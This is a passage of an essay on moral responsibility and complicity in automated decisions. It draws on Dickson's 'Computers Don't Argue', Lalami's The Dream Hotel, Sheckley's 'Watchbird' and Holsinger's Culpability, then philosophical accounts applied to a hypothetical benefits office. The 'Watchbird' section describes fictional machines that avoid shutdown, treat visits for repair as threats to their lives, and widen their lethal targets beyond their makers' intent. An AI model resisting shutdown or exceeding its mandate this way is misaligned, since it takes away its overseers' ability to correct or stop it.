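Michael Reynolds, Child's court-appointed lawyer, is the first to understand what has happened. He writes to a friend that his client is completely innocent and that he only has to explain this to the judge. He convinces Judge McDivot in less than three minutes, but McDivot still sentences Child to death.

McDivot's reason is that the computerised record lists Child as already guilty. The law allows only life imprisonment or execution, and it requires execution because the victim is dead. He writes to the governor that his sentence is ridiculous but that he had no choice. The law gave him none, but he could have refused to pass sentence and let his superiors discipline him. Judges have good reason not to set the law aside whenever they dislike a result, but McDivot did not object to the law on kidnapping. He knew that no court had tried Child, and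 a judge hardly oversteps his office by refusing to sentence someone for that reason.

Reynolds also makes a mistake, though a forgivable one. He has five days to file an appeal but does not, because a pardon seems quicker. The governor, however, is in Berlin to see the Wall. His secretary promises to show him the papers the minute he returns, but he then leaves at once for Washington to give his views on interstate sewage. The prison warden, Magruder, offers to let Child escape, but cannot promise to keep every guard out of the way. Then Child hears that the governor will be in his office on Friday morning, a day before the execution. He turns the warden down, confident that so fantastic a case must fall apart on its own.

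A pardon is the last chance to stop the execution, which is set for Saturday. The governor knows the facts, has the authority to grant the pardon and signs it on Friday, but he leaves off a routing number. The state's document service returns it with a punch card and instructs him to resubmit it with a form signed by his superior. A governor has no superior, and the office is closed until Tuesday. The story ends with this card, which also includes a threat to arrest the governor, and Dickson leaves the reader to infer that the execution goes ahead.

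The missing number stops the pardon, but *Dystopian visions*, a computing teacher's ICT in Education article on the story, attributes the ending to an out-of-office reply. The governor's absence wastes a fortnight, but he returns in time. The article concludes that programs should invite human input when the consequences could be catastrophic. It suggests, for example, that an artificial intelligence might propose a criminal's sentence and leave the final decision to a judge.

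Child's case should make us doubt that this is enough. About a dozen people handle it, and by the end the judge, the warden and the governor all know that he is innocent. But there is no procedure for reopening a record once a computer has marked it as settled, and no official openly acts without one. ICT in Education describes an everyday case that ended better. When a booking system would not accept a customer's credit, a senior administrator used her authority to change the price of the course so that the booking would go through.

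McDivot had less freedom than she did, but much more was at stake. Magruder, the warden, was prepared to smuggle Child out of prison. If Child dies on Saturday, it will be because a paper Magruder expected has not arrived, and Magruder will have to oversee the execution. Dickson does not say whether the warden would refuse. Most of the people in the file are part of a problem of many hands, but the judge and the warden know enough and can do enough for us to judge each of them separately.

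### Attendants who cannot explain the score

Any of Dickson's officials could have caught the mistake they act on by checking a fact. The agents in Laila Lalami's *The Dream Hotel* have no such fact to check, because the verdict they enforce is a prediction. *A Conversation with Laila Lalami, author of The Dream Hotel*, on Lalami's website, describes how agents of the Risk Assessment Administration stop Sara, a museum worker and mother of twins, when she flies home from a conference. An algorithm has analysed her dreams and predicted that she is about to harm her husband, so she must spend 21 days under observation at a centre for his safety. Sara cannot prove that she would not have harmed him, and the longer the centre holds her, the less chance she has to show it.

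KPBS (2025) notes that the agency does not disclose how it calculates the scores. A private company called Safe-X runs the centres and hires out the detainees as cheap labour. Its attendants therefore enforce a score that they did not set and cannot explain. PopMatters' *Laila Lalami The Dream Hotel* quotes Lalami's list of the attendants' names for the women, which includes "retainees", "residents" and "program participants" but never "prisoners". In a passage that ArcaMax quotes, the attendants bristle when one of the women calls the place a jail. New York Journal of Books' *The Dream Hotel* describes most of them as bored and some as dully sadistic.

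An attendant who says that she only carries out the agency's decision would be leaving out her power to make it worse. She cannot overturn the decision, but she can write a woman up for the slightest disagreement, and a write-up can extend the woman's detention. Sara's stay keeps growing because of minor infractions, according to a review in the Chicago Review of Books (2025). Pruitt and Joe had nothing more to do with Child after they passed on a decision, whereas an attendant helps to decide every week whether Sara goes home.

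Some characters in the novel defend the arrangement. One of them, whom Alta Journal quotes, says that a "forensic hold" is for the detainee's own good because it keeps her from acting on her impulses. If the prediction were reliable, holding a woman for three weeks might be justified to save her husband's life, and an attendant who sincerely believed this would be hard to condemn. But the detention stretches into months because of breaches of the centre's rules, and an infraction such as answering back to a guard seems to reveal nothing about whether she would endanger her husband at home.

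The Los Angeles Times review (2025) argues that private greed has produced a bureaucracy without due process. The hired-out labour supports this, since Safe-X presumably earns more when the women stay longer. But greed cannot be necessary for such a bureaucracy, because nobody in Dickson's courts and police stations profits from Child's death.

Even the detainees help to sustain the system. In *Punishment Without Crime*, an interview with Lalami for World Literature Today, Emily Doyle points out that Sara at first comforts herself with the thought that the other women are dangerous and she is not, which means she believes the algorithm about everyone except herself. Her husband and her lawyer beg her to obey the rules. Their advice is kind and probably prudent, but if every detainee follows it, the attendants never meet any resistance. The Chicago Review of Books critic sees a tension between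 protecting oneself and standing by others, and writes of "the costs of complicity".

Alta Journal extends the charge to all of us, reading the novel as asking what people can do once they admit their own part in feeding the technology. This is less convincing in Sara's case. She got an implant because she was exhausted after the birth of her twins, and its maker passed her dreams to the government. The review on ArcaMax leaves open whether she skimmed the agreement or the company made it vague on purpose. She contributed to what happened, but she knew very little about it and was the one it hurt. There is better reason to criticise her for being willing, early on, to believe that the other women deserved to be there.

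Lalami has traced the idea for the novel's surveillance state to a Google notification she received one morning in 2013, according to the Star Tribune. She told Doyle that the novel takes present circumstances to their logical conclusion.

### Letters, satire and the view from detention

Readers of "Computers Don't Argue" can read the entire file, which nobody in the story does. The comedy depends on their seeing both Child's explanation to Pruitt and Malagasi's theory about gangsters, a few pages apart. Almost every document is polite and looks reasonable on its own, so a reader can see how a decent clerk might have written it. But a letter shows only what its writer chose to put down, so we can't tell whether Pruitt felt any doubt before he sent his reply.

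Asimov's satire focuses on Muller and shows how pleasant taking part can be. The officials treat him with respect, his wife is excited, and his fear turns into patriotic pride. Dickson's clerks get no such pleasure from their work and pass the case on mostly out of routine. Muller's story suggests that people also take part in a machine's decision because someone has told them they are important to it.

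Lalami tells the story mainly from the side of the person the verdict hurts. The critic at PopMatters compares the constant monitoring with Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and with Michel Foucault's idea that governments train people into "docile bodies". Both comparisons are mainly about what surveillance does to the people under it. Sara can report what the attendants say and do to her but can only guess at what they believe. She has good reason to see them as petty or cruel, though they might have looked as harmless as Joe if readers had seen their letters to friends. Joe's note to Harry is funny because the reader meets it as one document in a file. Child, waiting in his cell, would probably think no better of a clerk who forwarded a kidnapping conviction and asked how business was than Sara thinks of the attendants.

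## Stories of makers and users at fault: "Watchbird" and "Culpability"

Dickson's clerks and Lalami's attendants served systems they had not built. In Robert Sheckley's short story "Watchbird" (1953), a man manufactures such a system and distrusts it from the start. In Bruce Holsinger's novel *Culpability* (2025), a family buys a self-driving minivan, and the mother knows more about it than she tells the others.

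### A loose definition of murder

In Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), criminologists have discovered that most people about to commit murder give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions. Seven American companies build flying machines, called watchbirds, that detect these signs and stun the attacker with an electric shock. Some murderers do not give off the signs, so relying on the signs alone would prevent only about 70 per cent of murders. The companies add learning circuits that let each bird discover new signs of murder and pass them on to the rest.

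The engineers in "Watchbird" give the bird a definition of murder from which to start learning. They define it as violence by one living organism against another, including "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions" of the victim. The definition does not require the victim to be human, makes no exception for lawful killing, and does not explain what counts as alive.

At first the watchbirds do what everyone hoped. One of them stuns a frightened thief who is about to shoot a grocer. Another knocks down a hired killer who gives off no signs because he feels nothing about his work. When he keeps trying to aim, the watchbird kills him. Violent crime falls by half, then by half again.

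Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Others stop an execution, a farmer whipping his horse, a hunter aiming at a deer and a fisherman whose family is starving. An old man with a weak heart dies from the mild shock he receives for trying to swat a fly. When one company begins switching its birds off, the other birds classify this as killing and start to count themselves as living organisms. A surgeon's patient dies because a watchbird will not allow the operation. A tired driver cannot turn off his engine because a car, like a watchbird, is made of metal and moves. Finally, the birds protect crops and the earth itself, so farmers cannot plough or harvest.

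The watchbirds now count far more murders than when they started, so they switch to shocks that kill. They ignore the spreading famine because it isn't an act that someone commits. Ordinary homicide rises by half because the watchbirds are guarding cars and spiders instead.

The watchbirds expand the definition of murder less than they seem to. Killing cattle and electrocuting a prisoner both fitted the engineers' definition from the first day. The only term the birds really stretch is "living organism", which nobody had defined for them. Macintyre, the chief engineer at one of the companies, admits that everyone assumed the machines would think as people do. A few years later, Wiener warned against this mistake of giving a machine a purpose that only resembles the one its makers want.

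Macintyre's employer, Gelsen, replies that they couldn't have written the exceptions properly without knowing what murder is and why it happens, and that if they had known, they wouldn't have needed watchbirds. He overstates the difficulty, because even people who disagree about whether an execution is murder all know that swatting a fly isn't, and an engineer could have written that down.

### The manufacturer who had doubts

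SFF Remembrance, a blog about old science fiction, calls Gelsen the closest thing the story has to a protagonist. When a government representative announces that every city and town will have watchbirds, Gelsen objects to the learning circuits, saying there might be a moral danger in letting a machine make decisions that rightfully belong to people. The representative reminds Gelsen of his own testimony that the birds needed the circuits, and says that holding the birds back on philosophical grounds would be unfair to the innocent people killed every year. Gelsen has no answer to this argument from better performance, which is the same one Calvin makes.

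Gelsen takes his worry to Macintyre, pointing out that no one is monitoring the birds. He says he feels morally responsible because he makes them, even though he did not invent them. He has even been thinking of getting out of the business. Macintyre tells him a watchbird is no more dangerous than a car or a thermometer. Gelsen admits he knows only roughly what is in the circuits, so Macintyre recites the definition of murder, including the words "living organism", and asks whether he sees how foolproof it is. Gelsen supposes that he does.

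Gelsen's conduct is hardest to defend after the accident at the slaughterhouse. He immediately works out that the birds probably now treat killing animals as murder. Until then he had only a vague fear, but now he knows of a specific fault. The birds still return to the factory once a week for a check-up, so he could start switching them off. Instead, he suggests that the meat packers mechanise their slaughtering, decides that the circuits need only a little adjustment and goes back to his paperwork.

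A review from the University of Sydney, *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, treats the story as an illustration of the law of unintended consequences, since nobody could program the birds for every eventuality. But an unintended consequence can still be foreseen. Nobody expected a watchbird to defend an ignition key, but after the birds intervened at the slaughterhouse, Gelsen could easily have predicted that they would also stop hunters and fishermen.

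### The Hawks

Washington eventually orders the companies to shut the watchbirds down, but the birds have stopped coming in for repairs because they now treat a visit to the factory as a threat to their lives. If people leave them alone, they will wear out in six months to a year. The manufacturers had been happy to take credit for saving the world a few weeks earlier, but when they meet again, Monroe, the president of one company, declares that they are not responsible because the watchbird was a government project.

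The engineers propose to build Hawks, which hunt down watchbirds and are faster, better armoured and quicker to learn than they are. The Hawks have no remote control, because it would be too slow, and no restricting circuits, because there is no time to design any.

Gelsen argues for letting the watchbirds run down. The representative replies that anyone who refuses to carry out the plan will be guilty of treason, and Gelsen promises to cooperate to the best of his ability. His proposal was open to doubt, since parts of the country already had famine and a year without a harvest would have killed a great many people. But he could have asked for Hawks that people could switch off. He raises the danger with Macintyre only after the Hawks are flying, and advises him to design something to hunt them, just in case. As they talk, a Hawk discovers that there are other kinds of living organisms to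 kill.

So the makers again release a machine that learns, with a loosely defined target and no way to recall it. Gelsen again objects at a meeting and then fills the order. He tells Macintyre that he doesn't hold him responsible: "It's me. It's everyone." Blaming everyone somewhat weakens his admission of his own fault. He is also forwarding dozens of lawsuits to the government. He accepts the blame but wants the government to bear the liability, a position similar to that of Monroe's president.

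### Five people in a minivan

In Holsinger's *Culpability*, many people also share the blame, but a reader can compare their faults. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the Cassidy-Shaw family is travelling to a lacrosse tournament in Delaware in a self-driving van. Charlie, 17, sits behind the wheel to supervise it. His father Noah, a lawyer, sits next to him with a laptop. His mother, Lorelei Shaw, a leading expert on AI ethics, is writing in the back with his sisters, Alice, 13, and Izzy, 11. Alice screams, Charlie jerks the wheel, and the van hits an oncoming car, killing a retired couple, Phil and Judith Drummond.

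Charlie tells the police that the other car was swerving over the centre line, but leaves out that he was texting. He was texting with Izzy, who admits it only when Detective Lacey Morrissey arrives with a search warrant for both their phones. Alice saw Charlie texting but did not alert her parents because, as SuperSummary explains, she was afraid of being a tattletale. When she saw the Drummonds' car moving towards the line, she screamed to make him look up. She tells her parents this weeks later, but a chatbot she confides in has stored messages in which she admits screaming at her brother instead of warning them.

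Noah was drafting a legal memo when he should have been watching his son, Charlie. After the crash, he refuses to let the children talk to the police and hires a lawyer for Charlie without telling him or Lorelei. According to SuperSummary, the lawyer will not represent both father and son because Noah was the responsible adult in the van and also the main witness to Charlie's negligence.

Lorelei traces Noah's fault back much further. She says he looks away whenever Charlie does something wrong, and that Charlie has learned from it. Noah answers that she was even more oblivious in the van than he was. He also reminds her that she insisted on buying a self-driving car because it was safe, so Charlie assumed he could take his eyes off the road.

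Later Lorelei makes a similar argument. She says the system is to blame because the company advertises the van as a place where it is safe to be distracted. Morrissey thinks Charlie would never have grabbed the wheel as he did if he had been paying attention. They could both be right. A driver who has been told he needn't watch the road is poorly prepared to take over when someone screams. Charlie is in much the same position as Jacinta, the passenger in Porter's scenario who had no time to respond, except that he had made his position worse by texting.

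The district attorney finds the van's automatic driving system at fault, and the Drummonds' family settle their lawsuit with IntelliGen, its parent company. Morrissey therefore cannot arrest Charlie, and she complains to Noah that his son is getting away with manslaughter because lawyers can blame the car. Her complaint has some force, since Charlie had apparently overridden the system, and Noah wonders whether the van would have avoided the collision if Charlie had left the wheel alone. The machine takes the blame for a person here, which is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, whereas the woman behind the wheel of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, was prosecuted.

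### What Lorelei built

For two years Lorelei has been working with a technology billionaire, Daniel Monet, on an algorithm for the van's operating system, and a non-disclosure agreement has kept her from telling her family. She also arranged the settlement with the Drummonds. So when she defended her son by telling Noah that the system was to blame for the crash, she was also blaming herself, though Noah did not know it.

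Extracts from her own book, *Silicon Souls*, appear between the chapters, and in them she is severe on her own profession. Humanities Tennessee's online magazine, Chapter 16, quotes her claim that the ethicist "cannot escape the prison-house of culpability". She argues that somebody has to decide in advance whether a car should kill an old man or risk harming an infant, and that whoever programs that decision shares responsibility for what the car does. Contemplative Inquiry's *Book Review* (2026) reproduces another passage, in which she writes that intelligent machines will be only as moral as people design them to be.

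Near the end of the novel, Lorelei tells Noah that Monet has adapted her algorithm for the Army and that weapons already use it. Earlier, according to SuperSummary, a swarm of autonomous drones flies toward a suspected missile depot in Yemen, reprocesses its data in flight and strikes two buses full of civilians. An officer tells a senator that such drones had previously cut civilian casualties by 70 per cent. Lorelei feels responsible for the strike on the buses as well as for the Drummonds.

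She still believes that automated driving will save lives, and she does not conclude that she should have stayed out of the field. She and Charlie visit the Drummonds' family to take responsibility in person, which nobody had yet done, although IntelliGen had paid the family compensation. Ethics Unwrapped's *A Novel Take on AI Ethics*, a review from the University of Texas, remarks that the book could just as well have been called "Accountability" because of its surprise ending.

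### Whether everyone can be culpable

In an interview with Tess Pollok, *Desperate Efficiency* (2026), Holsinger calls culpability "a collective mode of responsibility that touches all of us", and compares artificial intelligence with climate change in this respect. Dordt University's *On Culpability* (2026) similarly concludes that no one can fully own the consequences of the crash or be entirely absolved of them. The reviewer also credits Holsinger with insisting that design is itself a moral act.

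Critics disagree about how much *Culpability* is about machines. Tracy (2026), in *Culpability by Bruce Holsinger*, considers the novel essentially about the ethics of artificial intelligence, while Tapper, in *Dead Ahead*, finds a story about family at its core. Ethics Unwrapped thinks that the question of who is culpable may stay too far in the background, and that readers who have already thought seriously about the subject will not learn much.

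The way Holsinger came to write the book favours Tapper's view. According to The California Tech's *AI, Ethics, and the Art of Culpability* (2026), he started with "a very analog novel" about a family who have a small car accident for which everyone is responsible in some way. He was then shaken by his first ride in a self-driving car. So he had divided the blame among the family before he added a self-driving car to the story. The self-driving system brings in people who were not on the road, such as Monet, and gives the district attorney something other than Charlie to blame.

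If we are all culpable, however, the word no longer distinguishes between the members of this family. An 11-year-old who texts her brother has not failed in the same way as a father who is sitting in front to supervise him. Holsinger could fairly reply that he means something wider than individual guilt. But Morrissey is asking about individual guilt, and it matters to the Drummonds' family whether Charlie was texting or merely belongs to a society that relies on machines.

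The literary scholar Hollis Robbins reads the novel as a study of social class. In *Culpability (Review)*, she describes a family in the top 1 per cent who discover how much they depend on the top 0.01 per cent, and she complains that the book never addresses whether artificial intelligence will harden class distinctions or dissolve them. But the novel does show how class can protect people after a crash. Lorelei could arrange a settlement because she knew Monet, and Morrissey says bitterly that people of a certain demographic tend to get off scot-free. Robbins also suggests, perhaps not entirely seriously, that we are all to blame because we contributed to the data behind today's language models. That is a stretch, since contributing data did not cause Charlie to look at his phone.

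### Doubt without action

Gelsen and Lorelei both worried about their machines before anyone died. If Zimmerman and Rosen are right that all blame traces back to knowing wrongdoing, Gelsen may be the only manufacturer to blame, because the other six sincerely believed in the watchbird. This is hard to accept, since it means people could avoid blame by not thinking. It seems better to say that a reasonable manufacturer would have asked how the birds defined murder, in which case all seven are at fault.

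Gelsen deserves some credit for voicing doubts to people who did not want to hear them, and he was right. A manufacturer cannot have a duty to stop whenever he feels uneasy, because almost every new machine makes somebody uneasy, and the early results were excellent. But Gelsen's doubts gave him a reason to look harder than his colleagues, and he looked only until he was reassured. After the slaughterhouse incident, his doubts count against him because he can no longer plead ignorance.

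Resigning would probably have achieved nothing, since another company would have taken over Gelsen's region. But he could have stayed and asked Macintyre for a circuit to restrict the watchbirds weeks before Macintyre proposed one. Macintyre believed he could design it, but he suggested it only after Washington had ordered the shutdown.

Lorelei's doubts are harder to judge. Noah once found her curled up in the bathtub, ranting about the harm her work would do. But she has obsessive-compulsive disorder and has had irrational fears of hurting people since childhood, so she could not tell from her dread which of her projects was dangerous. She trusted the van enough to put her own children in it. She seems no more to blame for the crash than the engineers behind Tom's lifting robot, who could expect some accident but hardly this one. She had more warning about the weapons. Monet diverted her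 work discreetly, but SuperSummary notes that his business had a "military-industrial edge", and she could have asked what else he wanted the algorithm for.

Unlike Gelsen, Lorelei acts on her doubts, but she does so by taking on more work, because she expects the machines to be worse without her. When the Pentagon asks her to design an algorithm for defensive drones, she tells Noah that "somebody has to do it", so that the drones do not mistake a family of five for a truck full of terrorists. This is a more conscientious reason than Gelsen's fear of a treason charge, and it may be correct. It would also justify almost any contract, including the one that gave Monet her algorithm. Noah urges her to turn the job down and explain the dangers to ordinary people instead. She decides to write a book that does this, although the Army already has her algorithm.

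## The complicity objection and the replies to it

Lorelei feels responsible for the strike on the buses, although she did not choose the target. People who hand decisions to a machine themselves, knowing roughly how often it errs, seem to have more reason to feel responsible than she does. The complicity objection turns this thought into an argument:

1. Anyone who knowingly contributes to a wrong shares the blame for it.
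2. A machine that decides a great many cases will get some of them wrong, and the people in those cases will be wronged.
3. Whoever hands the decisions to the machine contributes to those wrongs.
4. The delegator can foresee that there will be some, without knowing whom they will affect.
5. So the delegator shares the blame for them.

In a hypothetical benefits office, a program recommends stopping 200 people's benefits each day. Five per cent of its recommendations are wrong, so 10 of those people are entitled to the money. An official must sign each stoppage before it takes effect. He reads 20 files properly and signs the other 180 unread. On average, the 20 files contain one error, which he catches, and the other nine people wrongly lose their benefits. Without the program, clerks would have got 8 per cent of the 200 cases wrong, or 16 a day.

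Two people in this office delegate decisions to the program. The manager brought it in, and the official, who is nominally the human in the loop, lets it settle 180 cases a day. One of the nine people who wrongly lose their money is Ruth, whose part-time wages the program counted twice.

### An accomplice needs a wrongdoer

In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) treats an accomplice as liable for somebody else's wrongful conduct, so there can be no accomplice to a burglary without a burglar. If the program is not a moral agent, it cannot commit a wrong that the official could assist. Alrawashdeh finds it nearly as absurd to say that a computer has wronged someone as to say that a heart attack has violated its victim's rights. Ruth has certainly lost her money, but the second premise claims that she was wronged, and the argument so far includes nobody who wronged her.

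Defenders of the objection can answer that the delegator is to blame whether or not the program is a moral agent. If it is not, they can point to how the law has long treated people who commit crimes through an innocent agent, someone or something that carries out the wrong without being to blame for it. If a man fills a syringe with poison and tells a nurse that it is medicine, the nurse who injects it is innocent and the man is the murderer, not merely an accomplice. By the same reasoning, a person who uses a program to stop Ruth's benefit is the main wrongdoer, which is a more serious charge than complicity.

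But unlike the poisoner, who wants his victim dead, the official does not want Ruth to lose her money. He would prefer all 200 decisions to be right, though he expects some to be wrong. He is more like a driver who looks at the road only some of the time than like a thief. The charge against him is carelessness, or recklessness if he has thought about the risk, and he can defend himself by showing that the risk was justified.

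Now suppose that the program is a moral agent. The delegator is then like an employer who gives work to a clerk he knows to be careless. The clerk wrongs Ruth, and the employer is his accomplice. (If the clerk's mistake was an honest one that anybody might have made, there is not much for the employer to be complicit in.)

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, gives a reason to treat an intelligent machine as innocent. He compares it with a company, which most philosophers are willing to blame. People create both for a purpose and leave them to work out the means. But the machine's designers determine the beliefs and desires behind its choices, so it is like a person who has been covertly manipulated, and we excuse such people. A company is also designed, but it acts through human members who make their own free choices.

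Parents and schools also shape a child's beliefs and desires, so Courtenage's argument works only if design constrains a machine much more tightly than upbringing constrains a child. He concedes that a machine with a sufficiently loose and abstract design might be free enough to blame. A program built to find people who should not be receiving benefits has nothing like that freedom.

An Act of 1861, quoted in Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021), lets English courts try and punish accomplices as if they had committed the crime themselves. The difference between accomplices and main wrongdoers still matters morally, because it affects what the official has to answer for. He may have to justify stopping Ruth's benefit himself, or only helping someone else stop it. Which of these he has to justify depends on what complicity is, and philosophers have given at least three accounts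 of it.

### Kutz on taking part

In a talk reported in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the legal philosopher rejects two assumptions that most people make, that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and only if they could control whether it happened. He reasons that when a large group does something terrible, each member can often say truthfully that he made no difference and had no control, and if those excuses work, nobody is accountable.

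Kutz replaces them with the Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Under this principle, a person who intentionally participates in the wrong that others do, or the harm they cause, is accountable for what they do together, "independently of the actual difference I make". To participate is to act with the intention of doing one's part towards a shared end. If I buy the wine and you buy the cheese for our picnic, each of us is participating in it. Although only I bought the wine, we can both say "We had a picnic". Kutz thinks people who can truthfully say "We did it" are accountable for what was done, including the parts they left to others.

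Kutz applies this to employees who say they only do their own small job. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz holds him complicit because he keeps working with the company, even though he may dislike its aims. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does research in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes no sense except as part of the larger project, and that she would hardly need to say this if she did not already feel implicated.

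On this account, the official is accountable for all nine wrongful stoppages because he is one of the people who can say "We stopped 199 benefits today". His accountability does not require the machine to be guilty, because the people in the office are acting together and the program is one of the things they use.

But the engineer's case differs from the official's in that a land mine that maims someone is working as intended, whereas the office fails by its own standards when it stops Ruth's benefit. Kutz could reply that the staff's common practice is to sign most files unread, and that they all know what this does to one person in twenty. That seems fair if everyone does know, but it would be unfair to a new colleague who believes that somebody reads the files.

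Pauer-Studer thinks that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Some people rationalise so well that they can believe "I only work in the lab" without any strain. She would ask instead whether a person's description of his job is coherent, given the rules that make up the institution. A basketball player may break a rule now and then, but he cannot reject the rules that define the game and still be a basketball player. (The case she uses to develop the idea is much darker, that of Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS.)

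Her test works well on the official. His signature takes effect because the rules make him the person who decides. He cannot rely on those rules to stop Ruth's benefit and then deny that he decided to stop it, even if he believes that he only passes on the program's decisions.

### Gardner on making a difference

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner holds that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without making a difference, an assumption Kutz gives up. On Gardner's account, main wrongdoers and accomplices both change what happens, and accomplices do so through main wrongdoers.

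Gardner gives the example of a parent who kills a toddler by locking her in the house without food and leaving for a month. A parent who lets another person poison the child does not kill her, but may be complicit in the killing. Killing, roughly, means causing a death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. A person who pays a hitman causes the death, but the hitman is the killer. Gardner thinks that torture, deceit and many other wrongs work the same way.

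Gardner does not discuss machines, but his definition gives a clear answer in the benefits case. A program has no responsibilities of its own, so no other wrongdoer comes between the official's signature and Ruth's loss, and the official himself stops her benefit. The manager, who gives him 200 files and time for only 20, contributes to the loss through him and is therefore an accomplice. She is not necessarily less to blame than he is, because Gardner's distinction concerns only how each of them causally contributes to the loss. Someone who pays a hitman, for example, may be just as wicked as the hitman.

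A colleague at the next desk who sees the official signing unread files could also be an accomplice. Gardner holds that preventing wrongdoing is everyone's concern, whoever the wrongdoer is. He adds that merely failing to step in is often not enough for complicity, because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. But this colleague is well placed to act, since mentioning it to the manager would take five minutes.

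Kutz and Gardner disagree about contributions that turn out to have no effect on the harm. Suppose an engineer wrote the part of the program that checks foreign pensions, and Ruth has never had one. On Kutz's view, the engineer can still be accountable for her loss, because he took part in the project that caused it. For Gardner, help that has no effect is at most a failed attempt to help, so the engineer is not complicit in what happened to Ruth. Gardner's answer seems right about Ruth, who would have no reason to complain to this engineer, but Kutz's is more plausible about who should answer for the program as a whole.

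### Lepora and Goodin on degrees of complicity

Neither account helps much in comparing the official with the manager. Lepora and Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that the blame for an act of complicity depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for his own act, how much he contributes, and how far he shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Their threshold for being complicit at all is fairly low, since contributing knowingly is enough, even without joint action or a shared aim.

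A summary of their framework, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the relation as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A person's responsibility depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew the result was wrong. Someone who has no responsibility deserves no blame. For example, bank tellers whom robbers force to help are complicit but not blameworthy, because they do not act voluntarily.

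The size of a contribution also depends on how central it was, including whether the wrong could have happened without it. Lepora and Goodin judge this by what people could expect beforehand, since morality is supposed to guide action. A contribution also counts for more when it comes late in the chain of causes. *What is complicity?* gives the example of an assassination, where firing the rifle is closer to the harm than obtaining it. It also matters whether the contribution can be reversed, and whether the person made the plan, adopted it eagerly or merely complied.

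Invented numbers between 0 and 1 show how the formula works. Suppose the badness of wrongly stopping people's benefits is 0.6. The official signs under time pressure, so his responsibility is 0.5. His contribution is 0.8 because nothing happens until he signs, and his shared purpose is 0 because he does not want anyone to lose money wrongly. His blame is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.24. The manager is freer, so her responsibility is 0.9, but she is further from the harm, so her contribution is 0.6. If her shared purpose is also 0, her blame is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.32. If she is somewhat pleased about the errors because they save money, and her shared purpose is 0.5, the second half of the formula adds 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and her blame rises to about 0.77.

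The ranking seems right, but the formula oddly does not multiply shared purpose by badness, so wholeheartedly sharing a petty thief's aim adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's. Also, if the main wrong is attributed to a program, and programs cannot do wrong, the badness is zero and the official escapes blame altogether. To avoid this, Lepora and Goodin must treat the office itself as the main wrongdoer. The factors are more useful as a list of questions than as arithmetic. For example, they help us see that a stoppage the office can reverse within a week is much less serious than one that costs Ruth her home.

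### Sixteen people or nine

According to the argument from better performance, the office deserves credit because it now wrongs nine people a day, whereas clerks would have wronged 16. This argument defeats the simple form of the objection. The manager could foresee errors under either arrangement. If foreseeing some errors were enough for complicity, hiring the clerks would have made her complicit in more of them. Every court, hospital and tax office makes mistakes that its staff can predict in general, so if the first premise were true, almost everyone who administers anything would be complicit.

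That the clerks would have done worse than the program supports the manager's decision to buy it, but it is no reason for the official to sign files without reading them. On a given afternoon, he chooses between signing 20 more files and reading them. If he reads them, he will save one more person on average.

Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, help to explain why the two choices differ. They argue that people may sometimes program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a human to do in the same circumstances. One of their reasons is that people can know the machine's behaviour in advance and adjust their own. The other is that nobody knows at the programming stage who the victims and beneficiaries will be, and this ignorance can provide a justification that is unavailable later. When the manager buys the program, everyone whose case will come up can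 expect the risk of a wrongful stoppage to fall from 8 per cent to 4.5 per cent, and they could all reasonably agree to that. Once Ruth's file is on the desk, the official can find out that she is the one who will lose, and he can no longer appeal to what she would have accepted before anyone knew.

Even the manager's justification depends on the errors falling more or less at random. A program that counts part-time wages twice will make most of its mistakes about people with part-time wages. Their risk may have gone up while the average risk went down, and they had no reason to agree to that.

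Gardner adds that a person can justify a wrong by pointing to the worse wrongs it avoided only if he committed it in order to avoid them. A manager who bought the program to cut the wage bill could not take credit for the seven people spared. This seems right about her character, but it would be a poor reason to bring back the clerks, because the seven people are better off whatever her motive was.

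### If someone else would have signed

The official might say that refusing would achieve nothing, because the manager would give his job to somebody else. Lorelei reasoned similarly when she said that somebody had to design the Pentagon's algorithm. Bernard Williams discussed this reasoning in his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences. In his example, George, a chemist in poor health with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

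A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams disagreed, because he held that each of us is specially responsible for his own actions, as opposed to other people's. He argued that a person loses his integrity if he must give up his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans make it useful.

Gardner reaches a similar conclusion about an arms dealer who says that if he does not sell the weapons, somebody else will. The dealer treats his sales as cancelling out the sales his competitors would have made. But he must justify his own sales, and he could appeal to his competitors' sales only if he were selling arms in order to prevent them, which he clearly is not.

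George might truthfully say that he took the job to slow the research down, and the official might have a similar defence. If the official's replacement would read no files at all, ten errors a day would stand instead of nine. Helping that one person is a decent reason to stay, and Williams's argument shows that George may refuse his job, not that he would be wicked to accept it. But the defence applies only to keeping the post. It does not explain why the official has never told the manager that he cannot read 200 files, which he could do without giving up the post to someone worse.

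### If one signature makes no difference

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the current to a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one button makes, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit thought a torturer who said that he had hurt nobody would be making a mistake in moral mathematics. Even if an act harms no one by itself, it can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

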